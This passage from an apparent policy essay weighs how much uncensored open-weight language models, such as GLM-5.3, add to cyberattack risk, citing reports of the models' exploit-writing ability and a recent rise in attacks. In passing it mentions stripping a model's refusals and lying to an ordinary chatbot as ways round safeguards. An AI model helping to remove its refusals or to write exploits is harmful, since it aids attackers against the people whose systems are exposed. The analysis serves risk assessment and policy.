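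This depends on how good the underlying model is, and open-weight models have improved quickly. The uncensored model that Lin and colleagues found most often behind public websites was a 13-billion-parameter descendant of Llama 2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Its developer, Z.ai, considered it dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks for further safety work. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. An agent that can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. Studies of crime from 2024 and 2025 therefore probably understate what a modified model can do now.

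Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that open-weight models close to the frontier remove the main obstacles to running long, automated attacks in secret. Saxe also complains that defenders can't use Mythos, a powerful closed Anthropic model, while attackers can download a near-equivalent. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that governments can no longer keep such capabilities from malicious people.

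Both arguments concern the release of capable weights, and neither shows that publishing an uncensored copy adds much further risk. Any additional risk comes mostly from people who couldn't or wouldn't remove the refusals themselves, and they also have other easy options, such as lying to an ordinary chatbot.

The timing of the recent rise in attacks doesn't show how much open models contributed. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported an increase that had begun in September, soon after Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. But attackers had also adopted new hacking software and were buying resold access to other models. To measure the effect of uncensored variants,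 investigators would need to record which model each attacker used, whether anyone had modified it, and what the attacker had tried first.
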